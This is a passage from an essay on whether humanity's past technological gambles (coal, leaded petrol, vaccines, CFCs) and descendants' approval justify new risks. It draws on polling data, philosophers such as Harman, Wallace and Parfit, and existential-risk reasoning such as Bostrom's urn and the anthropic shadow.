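In the 1840s Britain invested 7.6% of its national income, spent almost nothing on public education and used up minerals worth 1.75% of that income. Its genuine savings were therefore about 5.9%. In the 1760s they were close to zero, at −0.6% or +0.8%, depending on whether stocks of goods and unfinished work count as investment. After the 1760s, savings stayed positive except during major wars. They averaged nearly 8% of national income between 1860 and 1914, and over 9% after 1945. Britons' wages and consumption tended to rise more after periods of higher savings, even over a century.

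By this test, Britain more than replaced the coal it burned. It largely did what Jevons wanted without following his plan.

McLaughlin and colleagues then added the cost of Britain's carbon dioxide, which they estimated at £100 billion to £480 billion up to 2000, 96% of it since 1900. That is 10% to 50% of one year's national income at the time. Including it barely changed the savings figures, but they still called it "a big debt to future generations".

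This result depends on the price of carbon. The top of their range used a price of about £55 per tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2000, and lower prices for earlier tonnes. Bilal and Känzig's price is eight to ten times higher after allowing for inflation and exchange rates. At that price, the damage would come to about £4 trillion, or about four years' national income, which is more than Britain's genuine savings from 1946 to 2000. Britain would then pass the test only if the value of better technology were also counted. McLaughlin and colleagues think it should be, and on their figures it is worth roughly twice as much as the other savings since the war. The claim that inherited wealth covers the damage holds at the lower carbon prices, but at the highest it depends on how much of modern technology one credits to fossil fuels.

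These accounts also wrongly subtract worldwide damage from British wealth, although Britain hasn't borne most of that damage. The railways and universities are in Britain, while much of the damage is in hotter and poorer places. PIK reports that in the corrected version of the retracted study, regions with low incomes and low past emissions still suffer most. Bilal and Känzig found a similar but less certain pattern. The United States has emitted 509 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide since 1850, about a fifth of the world total, according to Carbon Brief.

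In 2022, floods in Pakistan killed more than 1,700 people and caused about $30 billion in damage and losses. Climate scientists concluded that warming had probably made the rain heavier. Pakistan has produced less than 1% of the world's carbon dioxide. Governments agreed that year to set up an international fund for such losses, but by the end of 2025 they had pledged less than $1 billion to it. Economists may call a change an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but this doesn't help a farmer in Sindh unless the compensation is actually paid.

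Optimists can answer that Pakistanis also inherited many benefits. Life expectancy in Pakistan has risen by more than twenty years since 1960, thanks partly to vaccines and to fertilizer made with natural gas. Jevons made a similar point when he wrote that Britain's steam engines had given every country with fuel "the possible basis of a new civilization".

The answer is right about early fossil fuel use, without which the world would probably be much poorer. But it doesn't show that all later emissions were worth it. Most of the damage comes from fuel burned since 1965, by which time engineers already knew how to build reactors, dams and efficient engines. A Pakistani farmer can be glad that people developed the steam engine and cheap fertilizer, and still wish that Americans had driven smaller cars in 1995.

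### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol is a much easier case to judge, because the warnings came early and there were other ways to get the same benefit. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that adding about one part in 1,300 of tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Knocking happens when fuel burns unevenly, and it wastes power. Midgley and his colleagues already knew that mixing alcohol into petrol prevented knocking too. But it took far more alcohol than lead, and the company could not patent alcohol.

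Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and in 1921 an international convention restricted its use in paint. In October 1924 lead fumes at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey killed five workers and put more than thirty others in hospital, some of them hallucinating. The physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes from leaded petrol would slowly poison the public. Sales of the petrol stopped in 1925 while a government committee investigated.

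Given about seven months, the committee examined 252 men in Ohio, mostly drivers and garage workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that harm might appear after longer exposure and asked the government to pay for further studies. The government left most of that research to the industry, and sales resumed in 1926.

Unlike the Victorians, Midgley's employers could not plead ignorance, because they knew lead was poisonous and only hoped the dose was too small to matter. Alcohol, an alternative to lead, was more expensive, and some of the additives that later replaced lead also caused pollution. Still, drivers in several European countries were using petrol mixed with alcohol in the 1920s and 1930s. With alcohol instead of lead, later generations would have inherited much the same cars and roads.

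The United States began phasing out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars. Lead levels in American children's blood fell by more than 90%, so in one respect people could correct this mistake much faster than warming, but the damage was permanent for those who had already grown up with leaded petrol. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, an average of about 2.6 per person.

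## Does the approval of descendants justify the risk?

Few people today are glad that General Motors put lead in petrol, but optimists think people are glad about most of the big technological risks their ancestors took. Pollsters rarely ask about this directly, so the nearest evidence comes from surveys on whether life has improved and on opinions of particular technologies.

### What people tell pollsters

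In August and September 2025, the polling company Ipsos asked 23,772 adults in 30 countries whether they would rather have been born in 1975 or in 2025. According to Ipsos' *Is Life Getting Better?* (2025), 44% chose 1975, 24% chose 2025, and the rest expressed no preference. South Korea was the only country where more people chose 2025. More than half of people born before 1980 chose 1975, while among adults born after 1995, 38% chose 2025 and 34% chose 1975.

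The same people gave more varied answers about particular parts of life. Fifty-two percent thought healthcare in their country was better than in 1975, and 24% thought it was worse. They split evenly on living standards. But 61% thought the environment had been better in 1975, and only 18% thought it was better now. These answers fit the histories of vaccination and fossil fuels quite well, although some respondents were probably thinking of other things, such as hospital waiting lists or litter.

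An earlier survey got more positive answers. In 2017, researchers asked nearly 43,000 people in 38 countries whether life for people like them was better or worse than fifty years before. Pew Research Center's *Worldwide, People Divided on Whether Life Today Is Better* (2017) reports that 88% of people in Vietnam said it was better, compared with 10% in Venezuela. The table compares some of the results with those of the later survey.

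| Country | Life is better than 50 years ago (Pew Research Center, 2017) | Would rather have been born in 1975 (Ipsos, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| India | 69% | 37% |
| South Korea | 68% | 19% |
| Japan | 65% | 32% |
| Germany | 65% | 46% |
| Sweden | 64% | 51% |
| Canada | 55% | 50% |
| United States | 37% | 49% |

The two questions differ more than they seem to. Being born in 1975 rather than 2025 means living through the past fifty years, which went reasonably well in Sweden, instead of the next fifty. So a Swede who thinks life has improved since 1967 could still choose 1975 because they worry about the future.

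Answers like these also depend heavily on how people feel about the present. Pew Research Center found that people who were happy with the current economy were 30 percentage points more likely to say life had improved, after allowing for age, income, education and gender. In Nigeria, which then had a Muslim president, 62% of Muslims said life was better than fifty years earlier, compared with 22% of Christians. Jacob Poushter of Pew told Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2017) that people in some countries that are doing well economically still say life has got worse, often because of recent politics.

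Most people support vaccines when pollsters ask about them by name. In 2018 the Wellcome Global Monitor, a survey of more than 140,000 people in over 140 countries, found that 79% agreed that vaccines are safe. In France one person in three disagreed, the highest share of any country surveyed. Opinion on nuclear power is less settled, as the swings in American and German polls showed. But these questions measure whether people want the technology now, not whether they approve of the risks taken to develop it. A parent can have a child vaccinated against measles and still condemn the doctors who used foundlings as a source of vaccine.

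None of these surveys compares a world that has industry and vaccines with a world that has neither. By 1975 Britain had been industrial for well over a century, and a baby born there that year could expect clean water, electricity and protection against polio. A preference for being born in 1975 or in 2025 therefore doesn't show whether someone approves of industrialization. The surveys also include only people who are alive to answer.

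Still, very few people would give up antibiotics and piped water to live as their ancestors did in 1750. Most people would probably approve of industrialization and vaccination as a whole if a pollster asked. It is harder to say what that approval would prove.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often choose by imagining how they will feel afterwards. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, gives the example of an evening when she could work on a paper or go to the cinema. She realized that if she worked, she would be glad of it the next day, and concluded that she should. By "glad" she means approving of the choice, not feeling cheerful about it.

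Suppose a fourteen-year-old girl is thinking of having a baby. She knows that if she does, she will love the child and will never wish she had waited. The first argument seems good, but it also seems to imply that she should have the baby now, and almost everyone thinks she should wait.

Harman looks for the principle that would make both arguments work, and calls it Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, people should prefer an outcome now if they reasonably expect that they will later have a reasonable preference for it, and that by then they will be no worse informed and no worse at judging what is valuable. The second condition rules out cases such as a drug that ruins people's lives while making them delighted that they took it.

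The principle is attractive because a similar one seems right for beliefs. If I know that tomorrow, with better evidence, I will believe that the bridge is unsafe, I should believe it today. This works because beliefs are always supposed to be true, and the truth about the bridge is the same on both days.

In Harman's view, preferences are different because what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom one loves, and that changes. The young mother's preference is reasonable because she loves her son. Before she conceives, he does not exist for her to love, so she does not yet have that reason. Later, she can admit that her life would have gone much better if she had waited and still reasonably prefer the life that has her son in it.

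A simpler objection is that the girl's reasoning supports two opposite conclusions, since she will also be glad if she waits, because she will love the child she has later. Harman agrees, but thinks this doesn't fully explain the problem. People who would be glad either way often conclude that they can't make the wrong choice, but the girl certainly can make the wrong choice.

Asking which choice would make a person gladder doesn't help either, because the worse choice can produce the stronger approval. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is only just managing. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If Mary stops at four, she will be mildly glad that she was sensible, but if she has a fifth, she will love him so much that she can't bear the thought of a world without him.

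Harman's most controversial example is deafness. Some deaf adults are glad that nobody cured them as babies, because deafness has shaped their friendships and their character. They think this preference is reasonable and their case is not special, so they conclude that parents in general should not cure deaf babies. Harman accepts that the preference is reasonable but rejects the conclusion, because a baby has not yet become the adult whose life deafness has shaped. Many deaf people dispute her view that it is better to be able to hear, but her objection to the reasoning does not depend on that view.

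The argument from past gambles has the same form. It starts from people who are glad of a choice that made them who they are, and ends with advice to people who have yet to choose. Some of this gladness is the kind Harman warns about. A man in Manchester who imagines Britain without factories is imagining it without his wife, his football club or anyone he has ever met, so he would prefer the Britain with factories even if the other had been a much better place to live.

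### Choosing for somebody else

In most of Harman's examples, people predict their own feelings, whereas earlier generations exposed their descendants to risks those descendants could not refuse. The closest everyday case is a parent choosing for a child. *Transforming Others* (Howard 2015) examines the reasoning parents use when they defend piano lessons by saying "you'll be glad I did it".

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defended a version of this reasoning, describing a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will eventually see their wisdom. Howard finds much to like in the idea, because it makes parents attend to what the child will actually value and lets them act when people disagree about what is best. But she tests it on a story about an old French clown, one of the Fratellini family, whose father broke his legs when he was a boy so that he would walk comically. The clown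 blessed his father for it and regretted that people now disapproved of such things.

The father could have predicted his son's gratitude, but that gratitude did not entitle him to break the boy's legs. Howard explains that the son's preference may be adaptive, meaning that he came to like what he had because he had lost the chance of anything else. Outsiders cannot distinguish this kind of contentment from real endorsement. She objects that the father deliberately narrowed his son's options and then counted on the son's satisfaction with what was left. She does not think a preference is suspect merely because it has a cause in the past, since all our values do.

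Her remedy is to predict the child's attitude under every choice the parent could make. If the father leaves the boy's legs alone, the boy will be glad of that too, and his gladness won't be suspect. The table applies the method to some of her cases.

| Choice | Attitude if it is made | Attitude if it is not | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on a paper tonight | Glad | Sorry | Work on it |
| Break a boy's legs to make him a clown | Glad, but perhaps only for want of other options | Glad, with good reason | Leave his legs alone |
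| Give a deaf baby a hearing implant | Glad, with good reason | Glad, with good reason | Undecided |
| Send a boy to school who is bored everywhere | Wishes he had stayed at home | Wishes he had gone | Undecided |

Where the result is undecided, the parents have to decide on other grounds, such as what would be good for the child. Howard does not conclude that both choices are fine.

The method gives different answers for industrialization depending on the alternative. If Britain had never industrialized, its people might be content, but many of them would be burying their children and would never have heard of antibiotics. Their contentment would be as doubtful as the old clown's, which favours the optimists. If Britain had instead built the same railways but limited smoke, paid for sewers in 1830 and compensated the handloom weavers, its people would also be glad of their history and would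 probably be horrified by ours. Their approval would be at least as well informed as ours, and it would count against the way Britain actually industrialized.

Howard and Harman disagree about whether expecting to be glad of a choice is, on its own, a reason to make it. Harman thinks it is normally a good reason unless something defeats it. Howard thinks it is no reason at all until the alternatives have been considered. The disagreement hardly matters for a choice between a paper and a film, because people know roughly how they would feel after the film. It matters more for history, because nobody can ask the people of the other Britain how they feel, and Howard's rule is safer there.

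Howard points out that even when a child's attitudes support a choice, they show only that it was a permissible way to treat that child. A daughter who already goes to an expensive school may be glad that her parents paid for extra classes, but somebody else may have had a better claim to the money. Similarly, the gratitude of people alive today doesn't show that the weavers or the enslaved cotton workers were treated permissibly.

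### Gauguin and success

An optimist might answer that success justifies some gambles. The best-known discussion is Bernard Williams's essay "Moral Luck", about a painter loosely based on Paul Gauguin. He abandons his wife and children in Paris and goes to Tahiti to paint, without knowing whether he can become a great artist. He succeeds, but if he had failed, he would have ruined his family's life for nothing.

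In *Replies to Symposiasts on The View from Here* (2016), the philosopher R. Jay Wallace reads Williams as arguing that success justifies the painter's decision after the fact. The painter cannot wish he had stayed in Paris, because his paintings make his life worth living to him. Since he cannot regret the decision, it turns out to have been justified. On this view justification depends partly on luck, which would suit the argument from past gambles. Earlier generations took a risk, it succeeded, and the people who live with the result cannot wish it otherwise.

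Wallace denies that being unable to regret a decision makes it justified. The painter's feelings reflect what he has become attached to since, and he wronged his family whether or not the paintings were any good.

Carla Bagnoli, one of Wallace's critics, reads Williams as saying that the painter's need to paint gave him good enough reason to go from the start, which explains why he has no fundamental regret later. Wallace answers that Williams plainly makes the justification depend on the painter's success, which nobody could foresee in Paris. Even if Bagnoli is right, her reading does not help the optimists, because a decision that was already justified when the painter made it gains no further justification from his later approval.

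A case in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* also weakens the idea that success justifies a risk. A drunk driver crashes into you and you lose a leg. A year later war breaks out, and you would have been conscripted and killed if you still had the leg. You are better off for the crash and may well be glad it happened, but the driver is just as much to blame. Parfit concludes that blame depends on the effects people could have predicted, so the driver's choice remains wrong even though you gained from it and approve.

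### Do we have to approve of the past?

Wallace thinks approval has a stranger consequence. He uses "affirmation" for a settled preference that something happened as it did. It resembles an intention, but it is about the past, so someone who affirms a past decision would make it again if they could. The opposite of affirmation is all-in regret, and nobody can coherently have both attitudes to the same thing at once.

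In Wallace's view, loving someone usually commits us to affirming what their existence depended on. Wallace calls this the affirmation dynamic. The young mother is unconditionally glad that her son exists, and he would not exist if she had not conceived him at fourteen, so she is committed to affirming that decision. In other cases, people can affirm something without affirming what led to it. For example, they can be glad that firefighters rescued a family and still wish there had been no fire.

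Wallace (2016), in *Précis of The View from Here*, argues that the dynamic extends beyond a person's own decisions to everything that had to happen for the people and projects we love to exist. In one version, which he calls the bourgeois predicament, philosophers love work that needs expensive universities, and those universities grew out of deeply unequal societies. Our attachments may also commit us to affirming wars and massacres without which the people we love would never have been born. Wallace does not think this makes the massacres better. He finds it absurd that our love commits us to affirming things that do not deserve to be affirmed, and calls his conclusion a modest form of nihilism.

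James Lenman (2016), in *La Révolution est un bloc?*, accepts that without the two world wars most Europeans alive today would never have existed, and that he cannot seriously wish himself and everyone he loves out of existence. But he denies that this stops him from deploring the wars. In one of his examples, he discovers that you have been selling heroin to his teenage son and storms out of the house to find you. Moments later a gas leak destroys the house. He is glad to be alive, and he is alive because of your drug dealing, but he can still wish that something more innocent had got him out of the door.

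Wallace replies to such cases that people can wish history had offered a better route to the same result, as the mother can wish she had been able to have the same child at thirty. But given the options she actually had, she still prefers what she did. Lenman answers that he does not need such a demanding sort of affirmation. He can want his life to continue, and be pleased with how he has lived it, without taking a stand on whether the Carthaginian Wars should have happened. He imagines the survivors of a chemical war who learn to make vaccine from the toxic lakes it left behind. They can be proud of their work without approving of the war.

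Lenman's view seems closer to how most people think about the past, and Wallace admits that he has no argument that the more detached attitude is incoherent. He just doubts that people who love somebody can sustain it.

Both accounts weaken the argument from past gambles. If Wallace is right, people who are glad of their lives are committed to affirming the cotton plantations as well as the spinning machines, if the people they love would not have existed without both. Approval that extends to slavery cannot show that a choice was acceptable. If Lenman is right, people can be glad of their lives without approving of the gambles that led to them, so their gladness is weak evidence that those gambles were acceptable.

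### Railways and who gets born

The claim that people owe their existence to the past raises a further problem for both gain and approval. A person grows from a particular egg and sperm. If your parents had conceived a child a few months earlier or later, it would have been somebody else. Anything that changes when people meet and conceive children therefore changes who is born. Parfit mentions the British miners' strike of 1974, which forced television to close down early and so changed the timing of thousands of conceptions.

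Railways also affected who was born. In 1850, a mill hand from Preston might have taken a cheap excursion train to Blackpool and met the woman he later married. Without the railway, he would have married somebody in Preston, or the same woman five years later. In either case, none of the couple's actual descendants would have existed. The people those descendants married would have had different children too, so the effect spreads with each generation. Parfit asks how many people could truly say, "Even if railways had never been invented, I would still have been born."

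Suppose one of the mill hand's descendants loses her house to a flood that warming made worse. She cannot complain that she would have been better off if the Victorians had left the coal in the ground, because then she would never have lived. As long as her life is worth living, burning the coal was not worse for her. This is called the non-identity problem, and at first it seems to help those who defend past risks.

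But if the woman cannot say that coal made her worse off than she would otherwise have been, optimists cannot say that it made her better off. Velleman, in *Persons in Prospect*, says the non-identity problem seems to leave no future individuals for us to harm or benefit, whatever we do.

Counting existence itself as the benefit, as an optimist might, doesn't help distinguish a wise gamble from a reckless one. Parfit leaves open whether causing someone to exist can benefit them. If it can, almost any history benefits the people it produces. For example, the descendants of couples who met as refugees would have gained from the war their ancestors were fleeing.

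Parfit concludes that a choice can be wrong even if it is worse for nobody. He imagines two medical programmes with money for only one. The first would test pregnant women for a condition that will give their child a handicap, and treat it. The second would test women before they conceive and advise those with a different condition, which would cause the same handicap, to wait two months until the condition disappears. With either programme, 1,000 more children a year would be born without the handicap. If the government cancels the first, 1,000 people a year can say that they would otherwise have been healthy. Nobody can say this if it cancels the second, because the healthy children would have been different children. Parfit thinks the two programmes are equally worthwhile, and the main purpose of a health service does seem to be to increase the number of healthy people.

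If that is right, both sides can restate their claims as comparisons between different populations. Critics can say that a policy left later people with worse lives than the people who would otherwise have lived. Optimists can say that people today live far better than whoever would have been alive if nobody had industrialized, which is very likely true and preserves a version of their premise that later people gained. The appeal to descendants' approval is harder to restate this way, because only one of the two populations exists and has an opinion.

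The non-identity problem also has limits, because it doesn't apply to people who were already alive when an innovation arrived. The weavers who lost their trade to power looms and the children who caught polio from Cutter's vaccine were worse off than they would otherwise have been. As the harm from warming comes closer, more of its victims are people who are already alive. Corvino's *The burden-sharing implications of the fixed-identity argument in climate ethics* discusses the recent suggestion that protecting people whose identities are already fixed is enough to justify a rapid move away from fossil fuels.

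### When approval is good evidence

Approval can still be evidence that a choice was right. Harman should spend the evening working on her paper because doing so is better for her, and she will be glad she did for the same reason. Her gladness does not make the choice right, but it is a reliable sign that it is. Later people's approval can likewise be a sign of their welfare, if it comes from the good the choice did them and not merely from attachment to the life they happen to have.

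Descendants' approval carries more weight when they know what harm the choice caused, including harm to other people, and when they compare their lives with a realistic alternative. Most survey respondents can do neither. Ipsos notes that 72% of the population in its 30 countries were born after 1975, so they were comparing their own lives with a time they had only heard about.

South Korea comes closer to a fair test, because it went from poverty to wealth within one lifetime. In 2017, according to Pew Research Center, 73% of South Koreans aged 50 or over, who could remember being poor, said life was better than half a century earlier, compared with 59% of those under 30. In Britain, which was already rich in 1967, 41% of the over-50s said life was better, compared with 66% of the young. The South Korean answers are real evidence that growing rich was good for the people it happened to.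 They are weaker evidence about technology, because the same people also saw the end of a dictatorship, and they were comparing two periods, not two ways of industrializing.

Vaccination passes the comparative test more easily. An adult who knows the risks of the polio vaccine is usually glad to have had it, and one paralysed for lack of it has good reason to wish they had been offered it. Leaded petrol fails the test. Drivers in the 1950s were no doubt pleased with their smooth engines, but few would have approved of leaded petrol if they had known about the harm and the alternative.

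Even the best-informed approval is mainly evidence of how a choice turned out. Howard describes a father who takes his child's modest college fund to the slot machines and comes home with four times as much. The child may be happy with the money without thinking that his father was justified in risking the fund. If the child says the money changed his life, we should believe him, but to judge whether the bet was reasonable, we would need to know the machines' odds.

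## How much does a good record tell us about the next gamble?

The history of technology can help us estimate the odds of the next gamble only if it includes the people who lost. Optimists about AI argue that people have gambled on many new inventions and mostly come out ahead, so the next one looks like a good bet.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas describes David, who looks for ten people who have reached 100 on a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this is no evidence that the diet is healthy, because David could probably have found ten such people even if it were quite unhealthy. If he had chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all ten had reached 100, that would be good evidence.

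Lists of successful technologies, like David's centenarians, usually include only survivors. Andreessen's list includes electric lighting, cars and radio, which lasted because people liked them. Asbestos insulation and thalidomide, a sedative that harmed more than 10,000 babies around 1960, were new technologies too. A fairer test would start with everything people were adopting in the 1920s, before anyone knew the results, and follow all of it, including leaded petrol as well as radio.

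The people who draw up such lists also tend to be the heirs of those who benefited. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) points out that European ocean-going ships were a catastrophe for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, and that better technology probably helped our species replace the Neanderthals. No Neanderthals survive to give their own account.

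Better sampling would make the record of ordinary harm look worse, but it would not add any existential catastrophes, since no invention has wiped out humanity. People disagree about how reassuring that is.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't return a ball to the urn, because they can't un-invent a technology. They have drawn a great many balls without finding a black one, and Bostrom agrees that the overall effect has been overwhelmingly good. But he writes that "we have just been lucky" and doesn't credit wise policy for the absence of black balls.

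His main example is the atomic bomb. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford, the leading expert on the atom, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Szilard was so annoyed that he went for a walk, and on that walk he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today.

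Bostrom imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs only a battery, a piece of metal and some glass, so any capable science student could destroy a city. Governments might close physics departments or confiscate the world's glass, but the secret would leak and plenty of glass would remain. Szilard had no way of knowing on his walk whether he lived in that world or ours.

Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it doesn't. For most of his discussion he uses a threshold well below extinction, counting an event as devastating if it kills at least 15% of the world's people or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade.

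The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, replies that luck is hard to prove. A lucky civilization would have a clean record, but so would one whose urn never held a black ball. Ćirković also thinks the urn is a very crude model because it treats invention as a blind draw, whereas engineers develop each technology from neighbouring ones in steps they can explain. He therefore wants researchers to map possible technologies and find the dangerous ones before anyone builds them. Similarly, a good car mechanic can't describe every part of an engine but knows what each group of parts does and which groups are likely to fail.

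The history of the atomic bomb gives each of them some support. Rutherford studied the physics behind the most dangerous technology of the century and did not foresee it. But by 1940 physicists were calculating how much uranium a bomb would need, years before anyone had enough to build one. If Ćirković is right, the best evidence about a new technology comes from studying that technology, and the record of other inventions is a poor substitute.

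### The rule of succession

Suppose, though, that people have only the record to go on. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to estimate the chance of the next result from a run of past ones. RobertHarling (2020) applied Laplace's rule to Bostrom's urn in *A toy model for technological existential risk*.

Let p be the chance that an invention is a black ball, and assume that it is the same for every invention. The rule starts from a uniform prior, which means treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely before looking at the evidence. For any given p, the chance of surviving N inventions is (1 − p)^N. Averaged over all the values of p, this comes to:

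chance of surviving N inventions = 1 / (N + 1)

So the chance of surviving 100 inventions is 1 in 101, and the chance of surviving 200 is 1 in 201. Dividing the second figure by the first shows that a civilization that has survived 100 has a 101 in 201 chance of surviving another 100. In general, after N inventions without ruin:

chance that the next one ruins us = 1 / (N + 2)

chance of ruin within the next m = m / (N + m + 1)

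After 100 inventions without ruin, the estimated chance of ruin is about 1% for the next invention but about 50% over the next hundred.

But nobody knows how to count draws from the urn. Robert Harling tried several methods, and they gave very different results for the next century.

| What counts as one draw | Draws so far | Draws in the next century | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year, starting with the first farmers | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
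| One year, starting about 250 years ago | 250 | 100 | 28% |
| One year of one person's life, since 1750 | 620 billion | 1 trillion | 62% |
| $1 billion of world output, since 1750 | 3.9 million | 37.6 million | 90% |

Every row has the same clean record, but the results differ because each way of counting puts a different share of all invention in the future. If the next century brings as many draws as the whole of the past, the rule always gives about 50%. RobertHarling warns against taking these figures too literally, but concludes that a harmless past can't make anyone very confident about a future with so much more technology.

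The uniform prior is also hard to believe. Before the first invention, N is zero, and the rule gives a 1 in 2 chance that the invention will destroy everyone, a probability few people would assign to the hand axe. In a comment on the post, NunoSempere wrote that Laplace's rule tends to give probabilities that are too high, and that he would allow some chance that the urn contains no black balls.

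Suppose somebody begins by thinking it equally likely that there are no black balls or that Laplace's uniform prior is right. After 100 safe inventions, they should be 99% sure that there are no black balls. The chance of ruin within the next 100 is then about 0.5%, compared with about 50% under Laplace's prior alone. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the hundredfold difference comes entirely from the starting beliefs.

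The rule also treats all inventions alike. Bicycles, zips and tin openers could never have killed everyone, so surviving them is no evidence about inventions that could. If only three of the past hundred were powerful enough to threaten humanity, N is 3, and the rule gives a 1 in 5 chance that the next invention of that kind will be ruinous. RobertHarling suggests that the black balls may lie further down the urn, since technology is becoming more powerful. If so, people would not have expected to draw one early, and they can't infer much from the fact that they didn't.

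### Nobody left to disapprove

The approval of descendants is even weaker evidence about existential risk than the record itself. If the people of 1,000 planets took a gamble with a 1% chance of killing everyone, and those of another 1,000 took one with a 90% chance, about 990 planets in the first group and 100 in the second would survive. If the gamble made the survivors rich, their descendants might approve of it unanimously on all 1,090 planets. A poll on a single planet couldn't show which gamble its ancestors had taken, or rule out any level of risk short of certain death, because everyone who would have objected is dead or was never born.

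This problem doesn't arise with recoverable harms because, unlike extinction, they leave people behind who can object. For example, the families of children paralysed by Cutter's vaccine could complain and sue.

Survival may still be evidence that a planet took the safer gamble, even if its inhabitants' approval adds nothing. Most of the surviving planets did, so an outsider who landed on one at random could reasonably guess that it had. Philosophers disagree about whether the inhabitants can reason the same way.

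### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that historical records systematically understate any danger that could have killed the people reading them. The paper covers natural disasters, such as asteroid strikes and enormous volcanic eruptions. In its main example, each period of history has a 50% chance of an eruption, and humanity has only a 10% chance of surviving one.

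Suppose 100 of 200 planets in this position have an eruption during one period, and ten of those 100 survive. The 100 planets without an eruption also survive, so only ten of the 110 survivors, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their records. The true chance is 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high. Ćirković and colleagues thought that estimates based on history deserved no confidence for events that nobody could survive.

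A similar worry applies to using the age of our species to judge its risk of extinction. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If natural disasters had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping them out each year, the chance of surviving this long would be roughly one in a million. But *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) considers the objection that a species may need a very long time to develop science. Any scientists would then find that their species had survived for a long time, however unlikely its survival had been.

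Thomas thinks these worries are mistaken. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where nothing threatens anybody. Jill has studied all of Earth's history and would have found out if an eruption had killed everyone there, so she can treat Earth's long survival as evidence that eruptions are rare or mild. Jack knows the same facts about the eruptions, so Thomas argues that he should reach the same conclusion. What Jack should believe depends on the evidence he has, not on the evidence he might have had, so it doesn't matter that he could never have observed an eruption that killed everyone.

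Thomas agrees that people who survive on a dangerous planet will usually find few eruptions in their records, but it is a mistake to forget how rarely such a planet has any survivors. Suppose Jack's records cover eleven periods and contain one eruption. If the true chance of an eruption is 1 in 2 per period, people survive that long on only about one planet in 700. If it is 1 in 11, the rate in Jack's records, they survive on about two in five. Jack's evidence, which includes both the survival and the single eruption, is about 70 times more likely if the true chance is 1 in 11 than if it is 1 in 2.

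The argument depends on a disputed question about how people should reason from their own existence. On some views, discovering which person you are makes it more likely that few people exist, which would change the calculation. Thomas replies that people shouldn't have to wait for philosophers to settle this before reasoning about chances in the ordinary way. His view seems stronger, because otherwise Jack and Jill should disagree about volcanoes even after sharing everything they know.

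If Ćirković and colleagues are right, optimists can't use humanity's survival to show that its past gambles carried little risk of extinction. On Thomas's view they can, but survival counts only as much as other evidence of its kind. People have now lived with nuclear weapons for about eighty years. If the chance of a war that killed everyone had been 10% a year, their chance of lasting this long would have been about 1 in 4,600, so the risk was almost certainly lower than that. But at 1% a year, their chance would have been 45%. Eighty years of survival is therefore little evidence against a yearly risk of 1%, which amounts to a 63% risk over a century.

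Surviving a single gamble is even weaker evidence. A man who survives one round of Russian roulette has learned very little about whether the gun held one bullet or three.

### Bromine instead of chlorine

Near misses can be more informative, because people survive to investigate them. One of the most alarming involves the ozone layer, which shields life from most of the sun's ultraviolet light.

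In 1928 Thomas Midgley, who had already put lead in petrol, helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for use in refrigerators. They replaced poisonous or flammable gases, and they seemed harmless because they hardly reacted with anything. For the same reason, they lasted long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight broke them apart and released chlorine, which destroys ozone. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of this in 1974. In 1985 Joe Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had been falling by more than 3% a year since the late 1970s.

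The chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, explains in an autobiographical chapter of *Paul J. Crutzen* (Crutzen and Brauch, 2016) how much worse the damage to the ozone layer could have been. Most chlorine in the upper atmosphere ends up in compounds that don't destroy ozone. It becomes dangerous when those compounds react on tiny particles that form in extreme cold, which is why the hole opened over Antarctica. Bromine doesn't need the particles, and atom for atom it is almost a hundred times as dangerous to ozone.

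Crutzen thought that if the chemical industry had used bromine compounds instead of CFCs, a catastrophic ozone hole would have opened everywhere, and in every season, during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause. Nobody had worried about releasing chlorine or bromine before 1974, and he concluded that "we have been extremely lucky".

Bostrom also attributes humanity's survival to luck, but Crutzen can identify the chemical reactions that would have done the damage. The industry did have reasons to prefer chlorine. Bromine is much rarer and more expensive, and companies used it mainly where they had a special reason to, as in some fire extinguishers. But their reasons for preferring chlorine had nothing to do with ozone. They were still lucky, like a driver who takes the coast road for the view and happens to avoid a collapsed bridge.

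Losing much of the ozone layer would have caused skin cancer and blindness and damaged crops around the world, but it might not have ended civilization. The ozone case is good evidence that an apparently harmless product can threaten the whole planet, but weaker evidence that people nearly drew a black ball.

### Setting fire to the air

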